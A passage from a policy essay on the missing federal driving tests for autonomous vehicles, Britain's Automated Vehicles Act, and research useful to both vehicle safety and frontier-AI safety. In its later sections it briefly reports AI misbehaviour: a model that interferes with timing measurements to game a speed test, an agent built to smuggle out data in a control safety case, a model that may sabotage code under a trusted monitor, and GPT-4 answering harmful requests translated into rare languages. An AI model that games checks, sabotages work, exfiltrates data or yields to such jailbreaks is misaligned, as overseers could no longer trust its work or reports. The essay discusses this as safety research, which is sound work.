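In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, a House subcommittee held a hearing on a legislative framework for self-driving vehicles. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor and the main author of UL 4600, testified that federal standards did not cover the safety of the "computer driver" (Koopman, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). He wanted the government to make companies follow their own industry's safety standards, which was the idea behind the 2020 proposal. Also in July 2023, NHTSA said it was planning AV STEP, a national program in which companies would share safety data and could get permission to deploy more vehicles.

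On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California regulators found that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise halted operations nationwide, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for filing incomplete crash reports. The agency could enforce its 2021 order requiring crash reports, but it still had no standard for how the car should have behaved.

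In an April 2024 letter to NHTSA, six senators led by Markey called the missing rules a "federal regulatory gap" and urged the agency to prevent tragedies instead of responding to them (Office of Senator Markey, 2024). They also pointed out that nothing in federal law set the qualifications or location of the remote workers who help driverless cars in difficulty, or limited the delay in their video link. Kidd (2024), in *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do*, welcomed the letter and recalled that IIHS had been sending NHTSA similar warnings since 2016, mainly about driver-assistance systems.

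The Biden administration formally proposed AV STEP only in its last days. In February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed some NHTSA employees, including members of the agency's small automation office, and more later accepted offers to resign. The administration announced its own framework in April and reduced what companies had to report about crashes.

Federal activity increased in 2026, but most of it concerned equipment. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, lists proposals to exempt cars without manual controls from rules on gear displays, windshield wipers, defrosters and brake pedals. NHTSA withdrew AV STEP in June, noting that industry expected few companies to join and that safety groups considered a voluntary program too weak. In October the agency proposed lighting rules that include cyan lamps for automated vehicles, as Carter (2026) reported in *NHTSA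 Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*.

NHTSA has also started work on a rule for testing how well autonomous vehicles drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the agency would first ask for comments on which "behavioral competencies" a car needs and how to measure them, and would try to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends. The Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda scheduled that request for October 2026 and stated that there was still "no uniform approach" to assessing these vehicles. In September, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first federal standards for automated driving competency.

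NHTSA continues to deal with failures case by case. In May, it opened an investigation into crashes in Texas involving the developer Avride, whose cars had trouble changing lanes and responding to other vehicles and to objects partly blocking the lane. Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that in September NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla had deployed its Cybercab in Austin without the exemption it needed.

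Congress is considering a new SELF DRIVE Act, which would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* says a company would have to prepare a safety case for each version of its driving system before selling it. A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, but it had gone no further by June. Other members of Congress have proposed narrower laws, such as a bill on robotaxis at emergency scenes (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). The law on driving competence is still much as Angwin described it in 2023.

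### Four explanations for the missing tests

Each of the likely explanations should have left its own kind of evidence:

| Explanation | What the record should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| Preference for self-certification and light regulation | Voluntary programs under both parties, starting before 2023 |
| Disputes over liability and state powers | Bills that stall over these issues while less disputed car-safety bills advance |
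| Shortage of staff and expertise | Slow investigations and reviews, and calls for more specialists |
| Distraction by existential risk | Fewer vehicle hearings and proposals after spring 2023, staff moved to work on advanced AI, or officials who give it as a reason for delay |

US federal policy has favored light regulation. The 2016 guidance and AV STEP were both voluntary, even though Democratic administrations wrote them. The US Department of Transportation's principles favor voluntary technical standards "whenever possible". Since January 2025, an executive order has required agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation. The government has classified even the planned rule on driving tests as deregulatory, reasoning that it would replace differing state laws with one federal approach.

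But self-certification alone can't explain why there are no tests. Carmakers certify their own brakes against a federal test with required stopping distances. NHTSA could publish a driving test and let companies certify that they had passed it, which seems to be what Morrison has in mind. He wants standards objective enough that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. That is much harder to achieve for driving than for braking, because a fixed list of scenarios can miss so much. Officials who preferred to wait therefore had a respectable technical reason.

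The clearest evidence from Congress concerns disputes over liability and state powers, which helped to stop the bill in 2018 and resumed in 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Representative Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the new SELF DRIVE Act, withdrew her support and voted against it. It also reports that members disagreed about limits on state authority and about whether the bill required enough data. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, had "grave concerns" about the bill's assertion of federal power. Koopman had warned in 2023 that NHTSA would take years to write rules, and that if Congress took away the states' powers before then, nobody might regulate the driving in the meantime.

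The SELF DRIVE Act split a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee almost evenly. The full committee later approved another car-safety bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1, according to Congress Docket, a legislative tracker. That bill would change safety ratings and speed up decisions on exemptions. Although the two bills differ in many ways, the contrast suggests that the committee had time for car safety but couldn't agree on who should regulate driverless cars.

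Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames one side of the liability dispute, calling the industry that profits from crashes the biggest obstacle to safer cars. However, his column is about getting the cars onto the road, which could happen faster with or without federal tests.

There is also good evidence of a shortage of expertise. NHTSA took almost two and a half years from opening its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot to reach a recall. Koopman thought that frequent software updates would "completely overwhelm" the agency's ability to manage safety through recalls, and asked for more regulators who understand the technology. In a report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes research on simulation, tests that mix real and virtual objects, and independent recorders to check what a car did. It was still finishing what it called "introductory" research into the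 AI techniques used in these vehicles and how to validate them.

The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because the agency became more active after losing staff in 2025. It published 14 deregulatory rules in one day in June 2026. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains how NHTSA reorganized the exemption process, which had been slow partly because officials repeatedly had to ask applicants for more information. These choices show one task competing with another for regulators' time. Engineers and lawyers who rewrite the rules on wipers and brake pedals can't spend the same hours designing a driving test, and the people who set that priority wanted to get driverless cars into service.

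### Looking for signs of distraction

Federal work on automated vehicles continued in the months after the alarm about extinction, which suggests that the alarm did not draw officials away from cars. The House hearing and the announcement of AV STEP both came in July 2023. In a March 2024 spending law, Congress asked NHTSA to report twice a year on its research and rules for automated vehicles. The House committee behind that request wanted the agency to hurry so that the United States would not lose its lead to China and other countries. The July 2023 hearing also had "Beating China" in its title.

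AV STEP took about 18 months to go from announcement to formal proposal. Federal rules often take that long, so the delay is weak evidence that alarm about AI catastrophe distracted regulators. The 2020 proposal had already gone more than two years without progress before that alarm began.

The senators' letter is a more direct test, because two of its signers had worked on advanced AI. In 2023 Markey introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, and Blumenthal proposed licensing the most powerful models with the Republican senator Josh Hawley. Angwin had cited bills of this kind as signs that officials were distracted. Yet both senators were among the six who pressed NHTSA hardest on autonomous vehicles the following spring. A letter takes far less effort than a law, so this doesn't prove that their work on advanced AI took nothing away from their work on vehicles, but it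 is evidence against the idea that lawmakers who worry about one subject forget the other.

Officials don't mention extinction in their own explanations. The senators criticized NHTSA for relying on responses after the fact, Kidd blamed the agency's inaction, and the transportation department under Trump blamed "years of AV policy inaction" under Biden. That last claim is partisan and omits how little the first Trump administration did to create driving tests. Still, these critics had quite different reasons to find fault, and none of them gave the explanation Angwin proposed.

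These documents are a biased sample, because the people who write letters and reports about autonomous vehicles are the ones who were not distracted from them. If a senator considered a hearing on robotaxis but held one on superintelligence instead, NHTSA's files would not show it. Committee calendars, staff assignments and interviews with former aides would be more informative. For example, the fellow who worked for the Senate Commerce Committee could say what the committee put aside, if anything.

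### Why an older gap doesn't rule out a later effect

The gap in oversight existed before the 2023 alarm about AI catastrophe, so the alarm didn't create it, but could have prolonged it.

The lack of a law since 2023 is weak evidence either way. Suppose that in any year Congress had a 10% chance of passing a law that required driving tests. The chance of getting no such law in the four years from 2023 to 2026 would be:

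0.9⁴ = 66%

Now suppose that alarm about extinction halved the yearly chance to 5%. The chance of no law would then be:

0.95⁴ = 81%

Congress would probably have passed nothing in either case. The 10% is invented, but any low figure gives a similar result, and Congress's record from 2017 to 2022 suggests the true figure was low. So even a large effect on Congress might not show up in the list of laws it passed.

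There is no sign that NHTSA moved rule writers to advanced AI, so any effect more plausibly came through Congress's time or the White House's priorities. The older explanations also still applied after 2023. If the fight over state powers would have blocked a bill anyway, a few more hours of senators' attention would not have got it passed.

A United Nations working party began drafting a global regulation on automated driving before the alarm about AI catastrophe and continued until 2026, a period of about five years. The regulation covers performance requirements and methods of assessment. The working party's parent body approved it in June 2026 with the support of the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Britain. The alarm evidently didn't stop this work, though the regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

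### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain began preparing its law on self-driving cars well before anyone planned an AI safety summit. A 2018 act required insurers to pay victims of crashes caused by these cars before recovering the money from whoever was responsible. That year, the government also asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that review the law, to work out who should be legally responsible for a car with no driver. After three rounds of consultation, they published their final recommendations in January 2022.

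The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit on November 1 and 2, 2023, and announced its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the same time. It introduced the Automated Vehicles Bill in Parliament on November 8. The bill became law on May 20, 2024, the day before Britain and South Korea opened the next AI summit in Seoul.

Under the Act, a vehicle needs government authorization before it can legally drive itself. It must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles for judging this. The principles must aim to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

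Careful and competent drivers are a stricter benchmark than average drivers, but their crash rate is harder to measure. Police and insurance records give an average crash rate for all drivers, but nobody keeps separate statistics for this group. The Act leaves that problem to the safety principles and the officials who apply them.

Each authorized vehicle has a company legally responsible for how it drives. Where nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Regulators can demand information, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorization, while separate inspectors can investigate incidents to learn what went wrong. A company that gives false or misleading safety information can be prosecuted, along with its senior managers. If such a law had applied to Cruise, its incomplete account of the San Francisco crash could have been a crime under rules written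 specifically for self-driving vehicles.

Most of this system still depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027, and brought forward small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, at the end of 2026 Britain has a legal test of safe driving but does not yet use it to authorize vehicles. The United States has many more driverless cars on its roads but no such test.

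### What two countries can show

The British case disproves the strongest form of the distraction claim, that a government preoccupied with catastrophic AI will neglect autonomous vehicles. Within about a week, the British government organized the AI summit, founded the AI institute and introduced the vehicle bill. Politicians in both Britain and the United States were discussing extinction in 2023, but only Britain passed a vehicle law, so such discussion isn't enough by itself to prevent one.

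Britain may have found it easier to do both because the two projects needed different people. The transport ministry was responsible for the vehicle bill, while the science and technology ministry ran the institute. The institute could also begin work without an act of Parliament, so it didn't compete with the bill for parliamentary time. A law on the most powerful AI models would have competed for that time, but Parliament had not passed one when the vehicle bill became law.

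The comparison can't measure a smaller effect. Without the summit, ministers might have finished the safety principles sooner or hired more engineers for the vehicle program. The comparison also can't show that concern about advanced AI helped the bill, because the Law Commissions had done most of the preparation by early 2022.

The two countries also differ in ways unrelated to concern about extinction. British regulators already approved vehicle types before sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A British government with a majority can usually pass its bills, and it doesn't have to share authority over driving with fifty states. Britain also had no large robotaxi industry to defend existing freedoms. Any of these differences could explain why Parliament acted and Congress didn't, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

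Comparing more countries would help, especially those where officials paid little attention to the risk of extinction. Germany also requires government approval for driverless vehicles, under a law it passed in 2021, two years before the alarm about extinction. That fits the view that a country's existing way of regulating cars matters more than its worries about superintelligence. To estimate the effect of those worries, a researcher would need to compare how quickly vehicle rules advanced before and after 2023 in countries with different levels of concern, and account for how many driverless cars each had on its roads.

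## Research that serves both purposes

Some researchers study how learned software fails in general, and both vehicle engineers and people worried about runaway AI could use their results. The more such research there is, the weaker the case that concern about catastrophe takes resources from vehicle testing. But the research counts as a benefit to vehicle testing only if it gives engineers methods they would otherwise have lacked.

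### A donor and a government program

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, invited proposals for a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its partners were Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient's main donors. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers, and listed it under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The call came out a month before the open letter of March 2023, so the alarm that spring did not prompt it, but some of the money came from a funder already concerned about catastrophe.

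NSF's program was meant to cover self-driving cars and robots from the start. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the program's researchers, calls the safety of autonomous control and robotics the program's "catalyst". In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on methods that would work beyond one specific problem. It required projects with grants above $800,000 to include experiments on an actual system, and excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate.

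On October 31, 2023, the day before Britain's AI summit opened, NSF announced the first 11 awards, worth $10.9 million. Seven were mainly about controlling physical systems such as robots, vehicles and power grids, and only two were mainly about generative AI.

Open Philanthropy's $5 million is a quarter of the planned total, but the public records don't show which projects it went to. For example, Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* includes tests on small autonomous cars. Its award record lists a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy as the source of support but doesn't give each one's share.

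### CRASH, a stress test for driving software

The award most directly about cars went to the University of Virginia for CRASH, a project that searches for failures in driving software and retrains it to avoid them. Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl published early results in *CRASH* (2024). The paper lists no funder, but it shares the award's title, and Behl presented the project at the program's 2025 workshop.

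The researchers simulated two cars on a two-lane highway. One ran the planning software being tested, and the other, the attacker, learned by trial and error to hit it. When the attacker could start from any of eight positions, it learned too slowly if rewarded only for collisions, so the researchers also rewarded it for getting closer to the other car. After training, it caused a crash in 97% of runs against a planner that followed fixed rules and in 90% against one that had learned to drive.

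Next, the researchers froze the attacker and retrained the learned planner against it, then trained a new attacker against the improved planner, and so on for five rounds. When each side trained only against the other's latest version, the planner lost what it had learned earlier. It crashed in 20% of runs against the newest attacker but in about 60% against each of the four older ones. When the researchers instead drew opponents at random from all earlier versions, the planner's average crash rate fell from 64% to 38%. When they favored the strongest opponents, it went from 56% to 58%.

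The 38% crash rate is less alarming than it sounds, because the attacker was trying to cause crashes and the researchers counted every collision, including any in which the attacker rammed the test car from behind. The planner knew exactly where the other car was, so the experiment didn't test cameras or other sensors. Kulkarni and colleagues call their results preliminary.

Stress tests like this can find weaknesses quickly, but they can't estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic, because they don't account for how likely each situation is. Estimating that rate still requires a method like the importance sampling that Liu and colleagues used on Autoware.

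CRASH is also one of many such projects. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord et al., 2023) tested a simulated vehicle with cameras and laser sensors, and found failures up to 18 times faster by learning which details the simulator could leave out. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang et al., 2025) used real crashes to make simulated attackers more realistic, which raised the trained cars' success rates by an average of 9.2%. In one comparison in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), cars trained on attacks chosen for how much they could teach crashed in 11.8% of test runs, compared with 18.7% for cars trained on recorded traffic. With so many groups working on the problem, vehicle engineers would probably have had similar methods without the Virginia award.

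### A monitor that can overrule the driver

Princeton's award was for what engineers call a safety filter, a monitor that tracks what a self-driving car or home robot is doing and intervenes when necessary. Two papers with Princeton authors show how a filter can work, although the award may not have paid for either.

A filter has to know whether the machine can still stay safe if everything around it behaves as badly as possible. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

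V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

Here x is the current situation and g(x) is its safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the machine takes action u and the surroundings change in way d, the resulting situation is f(x, u, d). V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have, starting from x, if it always takes the safest action and the surroundings always change in the worst way. The filter allows a planned action if V will still be at least zero afterward, however the surroundings change. Otherwise it substitutes a safer action.

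Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second, about 45 miles per hour, toward a stationary obstacle 30 meters ahead. If its brakes can slow it by 8 meters per second every second, it needs 25 meters to stop. The filter checks the plan every tenth of a second, during which the car covers 2 meters. It lets the car continue at the first two checks, which leaves 26 meters. Another 2 meters would leave only 24, too little room to stop, so the filter brakes.

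Exact calculations become impractical beyond five or six variables. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead trained one neural network to keep a robot safe and another to make it fail. They proved that the training converges if it starts close enough to a solution. A four-legged robot trained this way withstood tugs from different angles, while the same robot trained by an older method failed under weaker tugs.

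A filter could also make a machine too cautious to be useful. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with simulated four-legged robots that tried to reach each other's touchdown line and lost at once if they fell, left the field or caused a collision. Robots that used the filter during both training and play won more often than robots trained by eight other methods. Wu and colleagues also proved that a perfect filter leaves a player with no weakness that a safe opponent could exploit. But learned filters aren't perfect, and neither paper included tests on a car.

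*AI Control* (2023), by Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, tested a similar arrangement for language models, in which a weaker but trusted model checked code from a stronger model that might be trying to sabotage it. A car's filter can measure distance and speed, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how close a piece of code is to causing harm. The two monitors share a design, but a better estimate of V for a car wouldn't improve the code checker.

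### Whether the program continued

NSF held a second round, with proposals due in January 2024. According to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, one of the university's professors received $400,000 to make machines such as drones safer in unexpected conditions. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* lists that project as running until September 2027. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* describes another later award, which pays for finding and repairing driving-software faults that appear when a collision is close.

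Vehicles were a small part of the program. The agenda in ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by the program's lead researchers in February 2025. Only two, on CRASH and the near-collision project, were about testing autonomous vehicles. Several others were about robots or general methods that might also work for cars.

The web page for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program is now marked "Archived" and lists no further call for proposals. Existing projects can finish, but the program is not taking new ones.

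### Two earlier examples

The Future of Life Institute funded research that serves both purposes as early as 2015. After Elon Musk pledged it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, the institute announced about $7 million for 37 projects that July, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. One grant went to André Platzer, then a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to develop faster ways to verify physical systems that use AI, such as cars and aircraft. This verification means proving mathematically that a model of the system can't reach a dangerous state, which is different from validating the finished car.

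Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) combines such proofs with learning. They proved which actions were safe in a simple model of adaptive cruise control. The learning software could choose only from those actions as long as the world behaved as the model predicted. When it didn't, the proof no longer applied, and the software tried to return to conditions the model covered. The institute's grant may not have paid for this paper. Platzer had published proofs about cars and trains before 2015, so the grant supported an existing line of work that would probably have continued without it, perhaps more slowly.

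StreetHazards, a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, tests whether a car's vision software can detect objects unlike any in its training data. It first appeared in 2019 and is part of their paper *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. The researchers used a driving simulator to place 250 unfamiliar objects in street scenes. The software had to label every pixel as road, car, building and so on, and flag the pixels that belonged to an unfamiliar object.

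The usual method flags a pixel as strange when the software gives its best guess a low probability. But the probabilities have to add up to 100%, so when an ordinary pixel could be either road or sidewalk, the best guess also gets a low probability. Hendrycks and colleagues did better by using the raw scores from which the software calculates the probabilities. When set to catch 95% of the strange pixels, their method falsely flagged about a quarter of the ordinary ones, compared with about a third for the usual method. A car that reacted to that many false alarms could hardly drive, so StreetHazards was more useful for measuring the problem than for solving it.

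Hendrycks went on to co-found the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. Open Philanthropy gave him a fellowship in 2020, after the benchmark's first version, so the fellowship can't explain why StreetHazards exists. The example shows that someone who worries about extinction can also do work useful for autonomous vehicles.

### Four problems that cars and frontier AI share

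These projects can serve both purposes because cars and frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, fail in some of the same ways:

| Problem | Driving example | Frontier AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A car trained in dry cities drives in snow for the first time | A chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in English answers them in Zulu |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A car fails to notice that it can't identify an object in its lane | A model answers confidently about something it knows nothing about |
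| Wrongly specified goals | A car rewarded only for avoiding collisions stays parked | A coding agent rewarded for speed tampers with the timer |
| Rare failures | A car makes a fatal mistake once in 100 million miles | A model gives dangerous instructions once in a million conversations |

The Zulu example comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), by Yong, Menghini and Bach. They translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests when they could try several such languages, and to fewer than 1% in English. A newer research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, includes the question of why frontier models still learn goals that fail under distribution shift. Snow and Zulu both cause trouble because the training data contained too little of them. But the remedies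 differ, since the car developer has to collect winter driving data and the language model developer has to extend safety training to more languages.

Unfamiliar inputs contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movement. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

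One of NSF's awards at the University of Pennsylvania funds work on machines that recognize such situations and learn from them. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, quotes the lead researcher, Nikolai Matni, who gives the example of a four-legged robot that learns more about safety from slipping on oil than from hours of walking on flat ground. Matni adds, "I'm okay with losing a few robots". Neither a company carrying passengers nor anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe can accept such losses, so both would have to do this kind of learning in simulation or under close control.

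Developers can easily specify the wrong goal by accident. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to make a program run faster but instead interfered with how the test measured time. Vehicle engineers face simpler versions of the problem. Kulkarni and colleagues, for example, rewarded their learned planner for moving forward as well as for avoiding collisions.

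The two fields can use the same mathematics to test for rare failures. Under the zero-failure rule, about 3 million test conversations without dangerous instructions would show with 95% confidence that a model gives them in fewer than one in a million conversations. A computer can run test conversations much faster than a car can drive test miles, but the test prompts may not resemble what real users ask.

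Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed to estimate how often a language model produces a rare output, as it does for rare failures in cars. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, tried several estimation methods on small language models. Importance sampling worked best. But physicists had developed the technique by about 1950 to study nuclear radiation, and vehicle researchers were already using it, so a shared method does not always show that money for one field helped the other.

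### Safety cases in frontier AI

The clearest transfer is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, which frontier AI research has taken from older kinds of engineering. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. Nuclear plants, railways and military projects use them too, and the UL 4600 standard extended them to autonomous vehicles. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues explain how AI companies could make them for advanced models.

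*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which an AI company wants to use a language-model agent internally and has to argue that the agent won't smuggle out sensitive data. Testers build versions of the agent that try to do so, in a setting that imitates the company's own. The argument depends on three claims: that the testers got the agent to smuggle out data as well as it could, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and that the company has been cautious in predicting real behavior from the test results.

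Vehicle engineers have to make arguments like the second and third claims when they apply results from a track or simulator to real streets. The first claim has no close equivalent for vehicles, because a car doesn't hide its abilities from its testers. Frontier developers also have nothing like Waymo's crash record, since an AI catastrophe has never happened and they can't count near misses over millions of miles.

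Some specialists work on both nearer-term safety and catastrophic risk. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York wrote *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which applies one approach to both narrow systems and frontier models and requires the safety argument to cover the whole system in its setting. Engineers at York had earlier published guidance on safety cases for machine learning that uses pedestrian detection by a self-driving car as an example.

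Software also changes often in both fields, so a reliable way to tell which parts of a safety case an update has invalidated would save work in each. If donors worried about catastrophe funded such a method, vehicle engineers could benefit a great deal. So far, though, frontier AI developers have mostly borrowed methods from vehicle safety rather than supplied them, and they may compete with car companies for the same scarce engineers.

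### Where the transfer stops

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, encouraged researchers to study problems such as distribution shift as general features of learning systems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe examined real incidents and concluded that the earlier paper's vocabulary covers only part of what goes wrong, and that researchers also need to study the people and organizations around a system.

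The Uber crash supports their argument. A better general method for detecting unfamiliar situations might have saved Herzberg, but it would not have fixed the other safety problems. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. It had also reduced the number of operators in the car from two to one, and the one on duty was looking at a phone.

Khlaaf also wants to test each system in its own setting. Angwin's column in The New York Times gives the example of testing ChatGPT as lawyers use it. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) proposes that developers of other AI systems define operating limits as autonomous-vehicle engineers do. So even this critic of extinction talk thinks that one field can use another's methods. Test results from one use still can't be applied to another, because a model that is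 safe for drafting contracts may be unsafe for giving medical advice.

The researchers at NSF's workshop agreed that safety depends on context. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Scale also matters, since a software fault shared by a whole fleet does more harm than one bad driver.

Cars also have problems that language models don't. Deep-REAL's project description, *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, lists hardware faults and late decisions as causes of danger, along with errors in the learned model. At 20 meters per second, a delay of a tenth of a second adds 2 meters to the stopping distance. Testing whether a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen provides no evidence about a car's brakes or its ability to detect a child at dusk.

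This gap could narrow if driving software becomes more like frontier AI. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model based on Google's Gemini. If companies used such models to drive cars, research into why general-purpose models fail would apply more directly to autonomous vehicles, though engineers would still have to test the whole car.

### How large the spillover is

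Most money for preventing AI catastrophe probably now goes to work on frontier AI, although funders' records don't sort grants by the kind of system. Coefficient's grant to Epoch AI is one example of such funding, and Schmidt Sciences' first research aim is to characterize and forecast misalignment in frontier systems. The one large program that put these donors' money into research on physical machines has stopped taking proposals.

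By a rough calculation, little of the money has reached vehicle research directly. Two of the 21 talks at NSF's workshop were about testing autonomous vehicles. If those projects received an average share of the planned $20 million, they got about $1.9 million, or some $0.6 million a year over three years. The donors in Manifund's table gave $566 million in 2025, so that would be about a tenth of a cent of vehicle research for each dollar they gave. In the earlier illustration, vehicle validation needed one cent of useful spillover per dollar to break even.

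The calculation overstates the donors' contribution in one way, because it counts NSF's share of the money as theirs. But it leaves out Princeton's monitor and the more general projects, and it measures the research's cost, not its value. One good method for finding rare failures could save vehicle developers far more than $1.9 million. General research on distribution shift might also help cars even if it doesn't mention them.

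On this evidence, there is a small spillover to vehicle validation. The sources on these projects include no report of a company or regulator using the results to decide whether a car was safe enough for the road. That could change, since the latest NSF projects run into 2027.

Better data could settle much of this. If vehicle companies published more of their safety cases, researchers could trace which papers the companies cite and who funded those papers. They could also ask test engineers which tools they use and where the tools came from.

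NSF may already hold the most useful records, because its reviewers rated every proposal to the program. Those ratings show which projects narrowly won funding and which narrowly missed it. Comparing the two groups a few years later would show whether the rejected researchers did the same work with other money. If they did, the program added little, but if they left vehicle safety or never started working on it, the donors' $5 million helped produce research that would not otherwise exist.
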